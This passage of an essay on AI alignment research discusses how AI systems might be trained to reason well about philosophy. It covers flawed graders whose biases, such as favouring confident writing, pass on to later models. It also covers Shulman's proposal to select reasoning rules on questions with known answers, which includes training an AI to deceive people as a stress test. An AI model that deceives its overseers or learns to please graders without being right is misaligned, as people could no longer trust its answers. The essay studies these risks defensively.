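The answer probably depends on what the grader has to judge. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Checking that a chess move is the best available can be as hard as finding it, because both require considering every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Noticing that a word has changed meaning is more like checking a proof, whereas judging whether an argument would survive every good objection is more like checking the chess move.

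The evidence on human judges is similarly mixed. Cooper and colleagues' raters mostly agreed about the quality of short critiques, but the researchers in TASTE often disagreed about whole research proposals. Experience with weak-to-strong training suggests a student model can surpass a flawed grader, at least when the student can't easily learn to predict the grader's mistakes.

Random mistakes by the graders would slow progress up the ladder without necessarily stopping it, since they largely cancel out over many choices. But if all the graders overrate confident writing, the next model will learn to write confidently. It may also learn to reward confidence when it becomes a grader, and would then pass the mistake on to later models along with the skill.

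Even a perfect judge of skill might not lead to the truth. Graders in the 1890s would rightly have given Kelvin high marks for skill, yet his estimate of the Earth's age was far too low. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best possible utilitarian might reason no better or worse than the best possible Kantian. The ladder would then produce ever more skillful philosophers who never agree. He replies that people already know some things that reasoning in this formal sense would not explain, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false traces of a past. Whatever lets people know this might also work for harder questions.

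The essay also suggests training several different AI systems and trusting the answers they agree on. Their agreement would be good evidence if they made independent mistakes. But they would probably learn from much the same written record, and Kohli's nine models from seven developers amounted to only about two independent votes.

### Testing methods where answers are known

Shulman proposes that developers give AI systems different rules for reasoning, see which rules make the systems most accurate on questions with known answers, and then apply the best rules to philosophy. This way, nobody would have to recognize good philosophy. Shulman wants the rules to be few and simple, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in them. Developers would also train an AI to try to deceive people while following the rules, to see whether the rules prevent the deception.

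One rule could be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favored the other political side. Another could be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Shulman cites evidence that a rule like the second works in science. In some prestigious journals, only about half of published results hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and these studies seem to hold up about as well as they should.

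The plan assumes that rules which work on checkable questions also work on philosophical ones. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives some reason to think so. He argues that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Philosophers use many of the same methods, including logic, comparison of rival explanations and a preference for simple theories. The results from reinforcement learning also show that some reasoning skills carry over between fields.

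Two AIs could reason by different rules, do equally well on every checkable question, and still disagree about philosophy. Suppose one trusts its intuitions about particular moral cases, and the other trusts simple general principles and treats conflicting intuitions as mistakes. Both might forecast elections equally well, because they handle polls and economic data the same way. But they could give opposite answers when asked whether it is ever right to kill one person to save five, and no one could tell from their forecasting records which to believe.

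Sometimes a difference of this kind does affect checkable questions. Mathematicians also have intuitions about particular cases and a preference for simple general claims, and a proof can later show which was the better guide. Such proofs would be some evidence about how much to trust intuitions in ethics, but moral intuitions may be unreliable for reasons that don't apply to mathematics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an AI may need to start with the right moral intuitions, and hopes the training that makes AI very capable will also remove common human biases, such as neglecting how large a problem is.

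Readers discussed this objection on the website of Forethought, the research organization that published the essay. One reader suggested reasoning carefully about how checkable and uncheckable fields differ and adjusting for those differences, instead of just applying whatever worked in checkable fields. A reply, apparently from the essay's author, proposed also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. The first reader answered that this leaves open how to decide which answers are right, and that the rules should also seem plausible. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they bring back the human judgment that Shulman's plan was meant to avoid.

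Another reader argued that evidence can help settle questions that have no direct test. Nobody can observe stars that have moved beyond the edge of the visible universe, yet physicists have good evidence that they still exist, because well-tested laws imply it. The reader thinks ethics works the same way. The example is convincing for physics, but well-tested laws of nature do not imply whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five.

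Shulman's plan looks much better for young sciences, because developers can test it against history. He suggests checking whether an AI's rules would have led it to quantum mechanics from the evidence available in 1900. Developers could also choose rules using some old controversies, such as the age of the Earth, and test them on others, such as continental drift. They would need models whose training data didn't include the answers, which is hard to guarantee even for vintage models, which are meant to be trained only on old text.

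Developers would also need to avoid choosing rules that had succeeded by luck. With 20 historical controversies, each with two sides, a set of rules that amounts to guessing has about a 2% chance of picking the right side at least 15 times. If developers tried 200 such sets, about four would do that well. Testing the chosen rules on other controversies would expose most of the lucky ones, but the more controversies developers use to choose the rules, the fewer they have left for testing them.
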